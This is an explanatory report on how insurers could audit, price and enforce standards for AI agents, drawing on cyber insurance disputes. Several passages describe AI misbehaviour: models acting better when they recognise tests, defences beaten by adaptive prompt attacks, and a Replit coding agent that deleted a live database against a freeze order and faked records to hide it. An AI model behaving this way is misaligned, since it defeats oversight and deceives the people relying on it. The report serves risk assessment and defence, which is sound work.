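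Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can project a model's probability of failure without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*). Checking this would require seeing whether the systems Armilla rated as riskier went on to fail more often. For now, the per-model limit protects its insurers if the projections are wrong.

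### How a pass can mislead

The shop or the model's supplier may change the agent after it passes the audit, so customers may be using a version that wasn't tested. Munich Re cites 2023 research that found GPT-4's performance had worsened significantly over time. AIUC's 2026 submission lists ten groups of changes that should prompt a reassessment, from a new model version to a new type of customer. An auditor can test the live system, as AIUC does, and record its configuration so that the insurer can later compare it with the one in use. But a test attack on a live refund agent may pay out real money, so testers may have to use a copy and confirm that it matches the original. Retests during the policy catch later changes, though quarterly tests can catch them almost three months late.

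Developers can also tune an agent to the test, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose 50 of 200 attacks on the shop's agent succeed in the first round and only five succeed after repairs, which is the 90% improvement Kvist describes. If the shop's engineers merely blocked the phrases the testers had used, 40 of 200 new attacks might still succeed, and the insurer should base its decision on the new attacks. Labenz raised this problem with AIUC's founders, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks failed against people who could adapt. Human red teamers got past essentially all of the defences.

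An auditor can keep some tests secret, write new ones for each round, and give skilled testers time to adapt to the repairs. Having different auditors use different methods also helps. AIUC warns that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", which would leave an insurer with many policyholders who have the same undetected weakness.

Apollo Research warned in 2026 that some models may behave better in a test because they recognise it. Artificial tests can be easy to spot because their customers may have no order history and make strangely convenient requests. An auditor can make tests harder to spot by building them from real conversations, with the personal details removed, and can then compare the results with logs of live use. Suppose the shop's agent exceeded its authority in none of 5,000 tests but in 60 of 20,000 live conversations. The live rate is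 0.3%, five times the upper bound of 0.06% from the tests. Either the model recognised the tests or the tests were unrepresentative, and in both cases the insurer should use the live figure.

This comparison won't expose a model that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity to do harm. It may help to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, but finding none proves little if the reasoning doesn't match what the model did. If the auditor can get access to the model's internals, examining them could provide better evidence.

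Rare, severe failures are the hardest to find by sampling. If the agent leaks a customer's financial records once in every 200,000 conversations, the shop would have about ten leaks a year, but 5,000 random tests would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching one. Running enough random tests to find these failures would be expensive. Red teams can search directly for the worst outcomes, and near misses in the logs may help them decide where to look.

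An auditor can also examine, without running any tests, how much damage the agent's design allows. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have permission to do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and send information out or make important changes. The shop's agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds, so it does all three and the auditor can flag it.

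Some limits also hold however the model behaves. If the payment system itself rejects any refund above $200, then 1,200 wrongful refunds a year would cost the shop at most $240,000. The auditor can check the cap with a few ordinary software tests. The cap doesn't prevent leaks of customers' records, so the auditor would also have to check how many records the agent can reach.

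## Turning audit findings into prices, conditions and refusals

After the audit, the underwriter must turn the findings into an offer. Suppose a vendor runs the refund agent from the previous section for several retailers and has promised to repay them for any refund the agent should not have made. The vendor wants to insure against that cost. For each fault in the audit report, the underwriter can choose among seven responses.

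| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse cover | The fault could cause large losses, and the vendor can't or won't fix it | The insurer loses the premium and any influence over the vendor |
| Require repairs first | The fix is quick and easy to check | The vendor may go to an insurer that will cover it today |
| Attach a condition | A safeguard works only while the vendor keeps it switched on | Someone has to check it after the sale |
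| Exclude a loss | The insurer can't estimate one kind of loss, or it could strike many policyholders at once | The insurer no longer gains by preventing that loss |
| Lower the limit | Failures are rare but might be enormous | The vendor or its victims bear the rest |
| Raise the deductible | Losses are small, frequent and partly within the vendor's control | A weak company may be unable to pay its share |
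| Change the premium | The risk is acceptable, and the insurer can estimate how far it differs from the average | A small premium leaves room for only a small reward |

Insurers that refuse cover because of a fault will often offer it once the applicant has fixed the problem. One underwriter interviewed for *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, turned down any new applicant with an open remote desktop port, a common way in for ransomware gangs. The underwriter offered terms once the applicant had closed the port and the insurer had verified it. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, with two rounds of audit and time for repairs in between. Policyholders that fix the faults would keep their terms, while the others would face a higher premium or lose the policy at renewal.

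An insurer can also enforce a condition by making the policyholder bear more of a loss if it breaks the condition. Under an extension to Chubb's cyber policies, a policyholder that leaves a known software flaw unpatched for too long bears more of the resulting loss. An insurer of the refund agent could do the same if the vendor kept running a version that had failed its latest test. This penalty is milder than rejecting the whole claim, so an insurer that wants to keep the client may be more willing to impose it.

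Exclusions are hard to write. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because so many agents depend on so few models that one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. But if the refund agent invents a right to a refund, the model may have made up the rule, or the vendor's instructions may have pushed it to please customers. To find out, the insurer might have to run the same messages through the model without the vendor's software. That requires detailed logs, so an insurer that wants this exclusion also needs a condition that the vendor keep them. The exclusion also has to be narrow, because most of an agent's mistakes pass through its model at some point, and loose wording could remove most of the cover.

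How a policy's limits and deductibles apply depends on what counts as one loss. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1,000 refunds of $200 because of a single bad document, and the policy has a deductible of $10,000 per loss. If each refund is a separate loss, the vendor bears all $200,000, because no refund exceeds the deductible. If all the refunds count as one loss, the insurer pays $190,000. Insurers and policyholders have fought over this question with billions of dollars at stake, most famously over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies state in advance whether similar errors from one faulty dataset count as a single loss.

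### A formula for the premium

If the underwriter decides to offer cover, the next job is to set a price. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The terms are easiest to follow with numbers. All of those below are invented.

- Severity is the average cost of a failure. For the refund agent it is $200. Underwriters can estimate it from past incidents, including ones with no AI in them, since a leak of customer records costs about the same whoever causes it. Red teaming helps to show how bad the worst failures could be.
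- Probability is the chance of a failure each time someone uses the agent, here 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000. Until insurers have enough claims to work from, they can estimate it with performance tests.
- Exposure is how much people use the agent, here 2 million conversations a year. Insurers usually substitute the company's revenue, which is a crude measure. Trout and colleagues would rather get usage records from the model's provider, much as some motor insurers collect driving data.
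- The system factor adjusts for features of the agent that make losses more or less likely but are hard to measure precisely. This agent has good safeguards, so the factor is 0.9.
- The sector factor reflects where the agent works. An error in financial services can bring in a regulator, while the same error in a stockroom may only cause a late delivery. Because this agent handles money, the factor is 1.2.
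- The accumulation loading covers the possibility that one cause produces losses at many policyholders in the same year. Here it is 1.5.
- The profit margin is the insurer's share of the premium, here 20%.

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss:

2,000,000 × 0.05% × $200 = $200,000

The three adjustments raise it to $324,000:

$200,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.5 = $324,000

Dividing by 0.8 leaves the insurer with its margin:

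$324,000 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = $405,000

The vendor would therefore pay $405,000 a year to insure an expected loss of $200,000. That is a bad bargain if the losses are predictable. If the failures were independent, the yearly total would rarely differ from $200,000 by more than about $13,000, and the vendor could budget for it. Insurance makes more sense for a year in which a faulty update causes twenty times as many wrong refunds. A sensible policy would have a large yearly deductible, so that the insurer paid only when the year's losses were far above normal.

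The formula has no term for the insurer's running costs, so unless the insurer adds them separately, the $81,000 margin has to pay for staff, brokers and any part of the audit that the insurer funds. Using a single average for severity can also hide the most important risk. If the agent might leak customers' records once in ten years at a cost of $3 million, that adds $300,000 a year to the expected loss, more than all the wrong refunds together. An underwriter can also easily count a safeguard twice. If the testers measured the 0.05% failure rate with the safeguards switched on, the rate already includes their benefit, and a further reduction through the system factor makes the premium too low.

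The premium also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Even 5,000 tests without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 0.06%, which would raise the premium to $486,000. The accumulation loading matters more, and Trout and colleagues concede that it is the most uncertain part of the price. The premium would be $270,000 with a loading of 1 and $810,000 with a loading of 3, so an underwriter's guess about correlated losses can change the price more than any safeguard the vendor installs.

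### When a discount is too small

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. A 25% discount would save the refund agent's vendor about $101,000 a year. The vendor therefore has a good reason to install the safeguard that earns the discount if it costs $60,000 a year, but will pay the full premium instead if it costs $300,000 a year.

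Most companies would save far less than $101,000. According to Trout, technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit for professional liability cover. For a limit of $5 million, that is $15,000 to $150,000 a year, so a 25% discount would save between $3,750 and $37,500. A saving of $3,750 would pay for little of an engineer's time.

A refusal can cost the vendor much more than the loss of a discount, because a discount can't exceed the premium, while a vendor refused cover loses all the profit that depends on having it. Suppose retailers who insist on insurance bring the vendor $1 million a year in profit, and the underwriter won't offer cover without the $300,000 safeguard. After paying for the safeguard and the full $405,000 premium, the vendor is still $295,000 better off than it would be without those retailers, so it installs the safeguard.

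But the insurer also has to want the safeguard. One that justifies a 25% discount removes about a quarter of the loss the insurer is charging for, or $81,000 of the $324,000. Spending $300,000 to save $81,000 makes sense only if the safeguard also prevents harm that the policy doesn't cover. It might stop the agent from harassing customers who would never sue. The insurer gains nothing from preventing that, and if it demanded the safeguard anyway, the vendor could move to an insurer that didn't. Insurers will therefore tend to require only safeguards that save more in claims than they cost. Someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, would have to require the others.

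### How cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication

The best-known recent condition of cover is multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login that Travelers accused its client of misreporting. For years, cyber insurers competed hard for customers and mostly could not insist on better security. Ransomware claims rose sharply from 2019. By October 2021, according to PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* (2021), nearly all insurers required or were about to require multi-factor authentication for remote access to sensitive information, for both new policies and renewals.

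MacColl and colleagues found that the requirement had become nearly universal in the British market. One broker called multi-factor authentication "almost the price of admission", with very rare exceptions. In *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, Mott, Turner and Nurse (2023) describe a large broker that would not discuss a policy until the client had five security measures in place, including multi-factor authentication for staff with special access. Brokers had become enforcers themselves because they earn commission only if a client gets a policy. They checked clients' security before approaching insurers and told clients what to fix.

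The evidence that companies adopted the measure because of insurers comes from people in the industry. One insurance executive told MacColl and colleagues that the difficulty of getting cover had "driven much broader adoption". The two studies share several authors and appear to rely on the same interviews, so they aren't independent evidence, and neither includes a count of companies that changed their practice to satisfy an insurer. Some companies would have acted anyway, since ransomware was in the news every week. Still, a requirement from nearly every insurer, at a time when premiums were roughly doubling, very likely had some effect.

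Some very small British businesses could still buy ransomware cover without multi-factor authentication, because they had little to lose. One interviewee said that if a business paid £1,500 for its policy, it would be cheaper for the insurer to send a new laptop after an attack. Small AI vendors may escape scrutiny for the same reason. By contrast, Mott and colleagues reported that manufacturers and local councils were becoming very hard to insure. An organisation that no insurer will accept no longer has the prospect of cover as a reason to improve its security.

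It is less clear whether the requirement prevented many attacks. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied business accounts on a Microsoft system that had shown suspicious activity, and found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%. (All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells the technology.) The effect on whole companies appears to be far smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident reports from November 2020 to November 2021. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all remote logins, all administrators and all critical data were about 30% less likely to have an incident. Companies that required it for administrators, whatever their other answers, had no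 fewer incidents than companies that didn't.

Some of the gap probably comes from poor installation. In Insurance Journal's *What Cyber Underwriters Miss* (2022), Preston Miller of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that businesses often turn the measure on without fully configuring it, or let some accounts log in another way. An attacker needs only one such account. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, adds that large companies may face more skilled attackers, who can get around the second check. It also warns that Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately, so other differences between the companies could distort the result.

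The review concludes that how a company implements a measure matters more than whether it has it, and that requiring particular measures is therefore unlikely to reduce risk much. That seems too pessimistic about requirements in general, since Marsh McLennan did find a benefit from full coverage, but the point about implementation is a good reason to avoid yes-or-no questions. A company can answer yes to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" even if some accounts can log in without it, so an underwriter should ask which accounts can. Similarly, an underwriter of the refund agent should ask which payments can bypass the $200 cap, and have someone try to make one.

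Insurers also chose their requirements before they had much evidence about which ones worked. According to Marsh McLennan, most insurers emphasised multi-factor authentication, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and controls on privileged accounts. "Hardening", which means enforcing secure settings across a company's systems, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. Companies that did it were 5.6 times less likely to have an incident, but 96% of companies already did it, so requiring it would have changed little. Fixing serious software flaws within a week was a better candidate, because it was associated with half the risk and only 24% of companies did it. Insurers choosing conditions for AI agents should likewise look for safeguards that seem to prevent losses and that most applicants still lack.

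### Scores for fire protection and building codes

A condition of coverage sets a minimum standard, and a vendor that meets it gains nothing from improving further. Insurers can reward further improvement by scoring vendors and tying the premium to the score, as they have long done in fire insurance.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the AI exclusions, also grades how well American communities can fight fires. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which developed from a 1915 schedule, gives a community up to 105.5 points for its emergency communications, its fire department's equipment and training, and its water supply. The criteria come from standards written by bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date building codes. Property insurers nationwide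 use these scores and charge less where fire protection is better.

Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, combining how current the safeguards are, how well the company monitors the agent, how the agent performs under stress tests, and how the company manages its risks. Insurers could use the score directly in the premium formula. Suppose an agent with more than 80 points out of 100 gets a system factor of 0.9, one with 60 to 80 gets 1.0, one with 40 to 60 gets 1.2, and one with fewer than 40 is uninsurable. For the refund agent, the premiums would be $405,000, $450,000 and $540,000. A vendor with 55 points could see that ten more would save it $90,000 a year, and choose the cheapest way to earn them.

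However, a total score can hide a dangerous weakness, because a vendor with excellent paperwork could collect enough points to offset a poor result under attack. An insurer can prevent this by setting a minimum for each part of the score as well as for the total, which again makes the most important safeguards conditions of coverage.

Trout and colleagues say the fire and building discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite an estimate by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. The estimate is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show that the grading schedule led any town to adopt one. The incentive is also indirect, because the discount for a town's grade goes to property owners, who have to persuade the council to make improvements such as buying a fire engine. An AI vendor would have a more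 direct incentive, because it would both make the improvements and pay the premium.

Deciding how many points each safeguard deserves is harder. AI insurers lack the fire insurers' long record of claims, so their first scores would rest mostly on expert judgement. A new kind of attack could also make a highly rated safeguard useless within months.

### Can insurers price one AI company's risk against another's?

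The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will base prices on audit findings. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that AI insurers will set premiums by a company's size and industry, as most cyber insurers have done. Such prices may keep the insurers solvent, but companies would learn that spending on safety won't lower their premiums.

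They give several reasons. Data on AI losses go out of date quickly and are scarce, partly because companies hide failures when they can. Examining a company's systems takes expertise that most insurers lack and money that insurers competing in a fast-growing market would rather not spend. And since even developers disagree about how to secure AI systems, insurers can hardly know which precautions deserve a discount. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would spread good cybersecurity through discounts and conditions, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this largely failed to happen. They want the law to require testing, audits and reports of AI harms instead.

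Trout accepts much of this, including that insurers lose an important tool if they can't price a company's technical risk. But they can still refuse cover to a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as they did with multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests requiring AI vendors to adopt certain defences against prompt injection. Trout also thinks even crude prices would discourage risky business. If the refund agent's vendor doubles its conversations to 4 million, for example, its premium doubles to $810,000. Trout considers this useful because competition probably drives AI companies to release products too fast and too widely. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout calls this a case for "engagement and intervention" rather than blind optimism.

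The cyber data give Schwarcz and Wolff some support. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites one study in which revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims. In another study, of web hosting companies, business size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An insurer that prices by size is therefore using the most informative number it has. But the review also cites the cyber insurer Coalition's finding that policyholders running software its makers no longer supported were 3.7 times as likely to make a claim. An insurer can often detect such software from outside the company in minutes. Some company-specific risk was therefore easy to detect, so difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation for crude prices.

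Trout and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, pricing each AI system from its own test results. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, and tests measure the current version, whereas claims reflect past ones. This should work when the differences are large, so insurers can probably use tests to identify bad agents. In 1,000 realistic conversations, an agent that fails 5% of the time will produce about 50 failures and one that fails 0.5% of the time about five, which is enough to justify different prices. But insurers will struggle to reward the best agents fairly, because tests won't reliably separate them from other good ones. The refund agent's premium would halve if its failure rate were 0.025% instead of 0.05%, but in 5,000 tests that is the difference between one or two failures and two or three.

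Trout's point about conditions is stronger, because an insurer needs to know less to impose a condition than to offer a fair discount. It only has to know that the safeguard is worth its cost for most applicants, not how much it reduces one company's losses. But it still has to pick the right safeguard and check that it works, and the record on multi-factor authentication is mixed on both counts. "Protection against prompt injection" could become the same kind of box to tick. An underwriter who accepts any such defence learns little, because some defences separate the agent's instructions from the material it reads, so that hidden text can't redirect it, while others only try to spot suspicious wording, which an inventive attacker can disguise.

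The argument that crude prices reduce risky activity is weaker in practice, because it requires the premium to rise with actual use and to be large enough to affect the company's plans. If the insurer charges by revenue, a start-up that gives its agent away to millions of people pays almost nothing. Typical technology premiums are also small compared with what AI companies spend to grow.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the insurer is covering. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves make an exception for policies that guarantee how well an AI system performs a narrow task, which insurers have sold for years. A refund agent with a spending cap and millions of similar conversations is close to that exception, and an insurer could price its coverage at least roughly. Frontier developers are much harder to price because there are only a handful of them, their worst possible accidents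 have never happened, and each new model may behave differently from the last. An insurer would have to rely on conditions and refusals instead, with very little data for judging whether it had chosen them well.

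## Enforcing the standard during the policy and when a claim is made

An insurance policy usually lasts a year, but the vendor may change the refund agent's instructions, tools or underlying model every month. The audit covered only the version in use at the time. If each monthly update has a 3% chance of breaking an important safeguard, the chance that at least one of twelve updates does so is about 31% (1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 0.31).

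The cost depends on how long the fault lasts. Say the broken safeguard raises the share of conversations that end in a wrongful $200 refund from 0.05% to 0.5%. At 2 million conversations a year, that adds $150,000 a month in losses. If only a yearly audit would reveal the fault, it will last six months on average and cost $900,000. Quarterly tests cut the average duration to six weeks and the cost to $225,000. A daily check of the payment records cuts them to half a day and about $2,500.

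### Watching the product between audits

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring of AI agents to develop in two stages. In the first, testers repeat the performance tests and red teaming every quarter with the latest methods, and auditors recheck all the safeguards every year, as AIUC-1 already requires. This takes a lot of skilled labour, but insurers should learn from it which safeguards reduce losses and which tests predict them.

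In the second stage, model providers and cloud companies would automatically send insurers data. For the refund agent, the data could show which model version it runs on, whether the vendor has switched off the provider's content filter, how often the agent issues payments, and whether people still approve the large ones. They could also show that an agent insured for customer support has started giving financial advice. Cyber insurers have similarly moved from yearly questionnaires to continuous scans, and Trout and colleagues partly credit this change for the best-performing insurers' lower claims. But usage data mostly show whether a safeguard is on, not whether it works, so insurers would still need the tests.

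An insurer without such data depends on the vendor to report changes. A duty to report "material changes" can lead to disputes, because a vendor may honestly regard a new model from the same provider as routine. A safer policy would list the changes that the vendor must report, and the insurer could start from AIUC's list of changes that call for a reassessment. The vendor can't report a change it doesn't know about, so the policy might also require the vendor to use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one.

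The policy should also set out what happens after a failed retest. The insurer might give the vendor 14 days to repair the fault, with refunds capped at $50 in the meantime. If the vendor missed the deadline, its deductible could double, and after another month the policy could stop covering wrongful refunds. The insurer needs to agree on these steps in advance, because US state laws often restrict the grounds for cancelling a policy partway through its term. Refusing to renew is simpler, but the renewal date may be eleven months away.

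### What the applicant said and what it promised

An insurer's legal rights depend on whether the policyholder described a fact or made a promise. The statement "A person approves every refund above $100" describes how the agent works on the day the vendor applies. If the statement is false and important enough, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, or cancel it from the start. The insurer then owes nothing on any claim, even one unrelated to the false statement.

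If the vendor had the approval step when it applied in January but dropped it in June, its application contained no false statement, so the insurer needs a term that covers the vendor's later conduct. One option is a warranty, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes as a promise that something will or won't be done, or that a state of affairs exists or will exist. Another is a condition precedent, which the policyholder must satisfy before the insurer owes anything. The insurer can also exclude losses that result from failing to maintain the safeguard.

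US insurance law varies by state, and much depends on the policy's wording. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), filed against the Californian hospital network Cottage Health, quotes a cyber policy that used all of these devices. Even an honest misstatement by Cottage voided the policy if it materially affected the insurer's decision. The policy also excluded losses from any failure to "continuously implement" the safeguards described in the application.

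That exclusion sensibly made exceptions for cases where an employee carelessly got around a safeguard, or where Cottage replaced a safeguard with one at least as effective. An AI policy needs something like the second exception, since vendors often replace safeguards. It should also state what happens if the agent itself gets around a safeguard, because an exception for employees probably wouldn't apply to software.

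Britain's *Insurance Act 2015* limits what an insurer can do about a business's mistakes:

| What the vendor did | Strict US wording, as in Cottage's policy | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Lied in the application | The policy is void | The insurer can cancel from the start, refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| Made an honest mistake in the application | The policy is void if the mistake was material | The remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth |
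| Broke a promise to maintain a safeguard, then restored it | The insurer can refuse losses connected with the lapse | Cover stops during the lapse and resumes afterwards |
| Broke a safety term that couldn't have made the loss more likely | Read literally, the condition still lets the insurer refuse | The insurer generally has to pay |

British law gives insurers a proportionate remedy for honest mistakes by policyholders. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 had it known the truth. It received two-thirds of the proper premium, so it can reduce the claim by a third. Suppose the refund agent's vendor paid $405,000 but made an honest mistake about human approval, and the correct premium was $540,000. The insurer would pay 75% of a $2 million claim, or $1.5 million. If the insurer would have excluded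 unapproved refunds, it can treat the policy as containing that exclusion. If it would have refused to cover the vendor, it can reject the claim but must return the premium.

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer can't reject a claim over a broken safety term if the policyholder shows that breaking it could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. The insurer doesn't have to prove that the broken term caused the loss. The notes to the Act explain that an insurer should still pay for flood damage if the policyholder fitted the wrong window lock. The rule doesn't apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially.

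### Three cyber disputes

Courts have given little guidance on AI policies so far. In 2026, the law firm Haynes Boone described AI exclusions as "new and untested". In its client alert *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the law firm Shumaker expects insurers to contest AI claims under older wording too. For example, an insurer might argue that harm from software a company deployed on purpose was not an accidental "occurrence", the usual trigger for general liability cover. The alert cites no court decision on an AI policy. Disputes over cyber policies are the closest guide.

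The electronics manufacturer International Control Services (ICS) said in its application to Travelers that it required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access". The policy began on 4 April 2022, and SeedPod Cyber's *How to fill out a cyber insurance application with confidence* (2022) puts its size at $1 million. Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers sued in July, alleging that ICS had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth.

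In August the two sides agreed to void the policy from its start. According to Insurance Journal, ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs. No court decided whether ICS's answer was false. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* suggests Travelers might have struggled to win. The question left room for argument because it never mentioned servers. An auditor who tried to log in to a server with only a password might have found the problem before Travelers issued the policy.

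The Cottage dispute began in 2013, when about 32,500 patients' records were allegedly open to anyone on the internet for two months. Columbia Casualty funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients and spent over $1 million more on lawyers and the response to the breach, but reserved the right to reclaim the money. It alleged that Cottage had given false answers about its security, including whether it installed software fixes within 30 days. Cottage had also stated that it required contractors to have enough money or insurance to pay for a privacy breach, but the insurer alleged that the contractor involved had neither.

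Columbia Casualty first sued in May 2015. A federal court dismissed the case that July because the insurer had skipped the dispute resolution its own policy required (Mintz, *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA’s Cyber Insurance Lawsuit*, 2015). The court did not rule on the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). The insurer sued again in 2016, and Law360's *4 Key Cybersecurity Insurance Cases To Watch* (2017) reported that the dispute was heading for trial in a California court. The dispute does not seem to have produced a published ruling on the exclusion.

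The state of California did more than the insurer to improve Cottage's security. Its attorney general reached a settlement in November 2017 that required Cottage to pay a $2 million penalty and improve its data security, according to Advisen, which collects data on cyber losses. By then Cottage had suffered a second leak, affecting 4,596 patients. The insurer sued to recover money and end the coverage, which would not have made the hospitals' computers safer.

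A ransomware attack in February 2024 disabled about 80% of the Canadian city of Hamilton's network. The city refused to pay a ransom of roughly C$18.5 million, and by July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on response and recovery. CHCH, a local broadcaster, reports that the city claimed C$5 million from its insurer. The insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded losses whose root cause was a lack of multi-factor authentication, and the city had not fully installed it. According to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025), the city had the decision reviewed independently and did not sue. It has since improved its security and renewed its insurance.

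Hamilton had plenty of warning. The Hamilton Independent reports that a 2021 audit identified critical weaknesses and that the city left most of the audit's recommendations undone. The city's auditor general blamed a lack of resources, stable leadership and institutional support. The insurer asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022. A councillor said that the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply, and complained that staff had not told the council. Because the exclusion protected the insurer from paying for losses caused by the missing safeguard, the insurer had less reason to make sure that the city installed it. The insurer might have done more good by setting a deadline and warning the elected council if staff missed it.

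### How well refusing to pay enforces a standard

An insurer would encourage applicants to lie if it paid every claim regardless of what they had told it. The threat of having a claim refused gives them a reason to be honest, but often a weak one. Suppose the refund agent's vendor can save $300,000 a year by leaving out a safeguard and claiming to have it. If it has a 5% chance each year of a $2 million claim, and the insurer would discover the lie half the time, the expected penalty is only $50,000 a year, so the vendor saves money by lying. A quarterly test would be a much stronger deterrent if it would expose the missing safeguard and cost the vendor clients worth $1 million a year in profit.

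An insurer's refusal to pay also comes after the harm, and the victim may bear the loss. In Britain, D&S Storage stored meat for a company called Scotbeef and had promised its insurer, Lonham, to trade on certain terms. The meat was damaged, and D&S went into liquidation. Insurance Business' *Court of Appeal clarifies Insurance Act 2015 with Scotbeef case decision* reports that Scotbeef used a 2010 law to claim directly from the insurer and won in the High Court. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2025. The law firm Keoghs explains that D&S had broken its promises about trading terms and never put the breach right, so Lonham owed nothing. A bank's customers could also go uncompensated if an insolvent AI vendor had broken a policy condition they knew nothing about.

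One solution is for the insurer to pay the victim first and then reclaim the money from the policyholder, as Columbia Casualty tried to do with Cottage. The policyholder still faces a penalty for breaking its promises. The insurer bears the loss if the policyholder can't repay it, so it has a good reason to audit a judgment-proof start-up carefully. The insurer would probably charge more for taking on that risk.

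Strict terms can also put off buyers. A vendor may not want to pay $405,000 for a policy that one mistaken answer could void, and such a policy does little to reassure a bank that requires its vendors to have insurance. Proportionate remedies reduce this problem, but they also reduce the penalty for carelessness.

US courts also limit insurers by interpreting exclusions narrowly and against them, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog that presents the policyholder's side. They have also found cover where only some allegations fell within an exclusion. A precise requirement, such as "the payment system rejects refunds above $200", is therefore as useful in court as in an audit.

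The greatest danger is that insurers will refuse claims instead of auditing applicants. It costs an insurer almost nothing to ask applicants fifty questions, collect their premiums, and check the answers only after an expensive claim. This may protect the insurer's profits, but a vendor that lacks a safeguard won't find out until the safeguard is needed.

### The evidence an AI claim requires

After a serious failure, the first job is to stop the agent. Cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines and have lawyers and investigators on call. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to add specialists who can isolate an agent or return it to a safe version. The specialists should save a copy of the faulty system before repairing it, since the repair may destroy evidence.

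The insurer then has to establish what happened and whether the policy covers it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $2 million over a weekend. The insurer would need:

- the same records of messages, payments and approvals that an auditor checks
- the versions of the model, the vendor's instructions and the safety filters, with the date of each change
- a record of who had permission to override the refund cap
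- earlier test results and near misses, which show whether the vendor knew about the weakness

With these records, a claims adjuster (the person who investigates a claim for the insurer) can compare what the vendor did with what it had promised, instead of relying almost entirely on the vendor's own account. The adjuster might find that an engineer removed the refund cap, in breach of a condition, or that the cap was in place but the agent split large refunds into many small ones, a loss the policy may well cover.

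The insurer has to require this evidence when it sells the policy, because much of it can't be recreated later. The model's provider may have withdrawn the version involved. Trout and colleagues point out that if an attacker hid instructions on a web page, the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. The same model can also give different answers to the same message, so an agent that behaves well when an investigator repeats the conversation may still have failed the first time. Investigators can repeat the conversation hundreds of times to estimate how often the failure occurs, but only if they have the original messages and settings.

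The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own records. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database after being ordered to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 false records that covered up the deletion. An insurer could require the vendor to send logs to separate storage that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. Few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, so the insurer can leave most of the records unread. Storing them still costs money and creates a privacy risk, so there is reason to limit how long the vendor keeps customers' messages.

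### Feeding claims back into the standard

An insurer can use each claim to check its standard against a real loss. If the vendor broke a requirement that would have prevented the loss, the requirement may be sound but the monitoring too weak. If the vendor met the requirement and the loss happened anyway, the safeguard or its test needs to change. If no requirement addressed the cause, the standard may need a new one, provided the loss is likely to recur and a safeguard against it is worth the cost.

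To choose among these responses, the insurer needs a more detailed explanation than "the chatbot hallucinated". Trout and colleagues recommend that incident reports cover the system's design and training, what triggered the failure, and the agent's errors in observing, reasoning or acting. They also want investigators to examine the company's decisions, as aviation investigators do. For example, the refund agent's vendor may have ignored a failed test because it wanted to release an update before the holidays, and better training data would not fix that. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require such a structured report before settling a major claim.

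However, an insurer can draw the wrong conclusion from one claim, or even several. If three vendors that suffered losses all used the same filter, the filter may be defective, or it may just be the most popular one. To tell which, the insurer needs to know how many of its other policyholders use the filter without a loss. Few AI insurers will have enough policyholders to tell on their own, so Trout and colleagues want them to pool their data.

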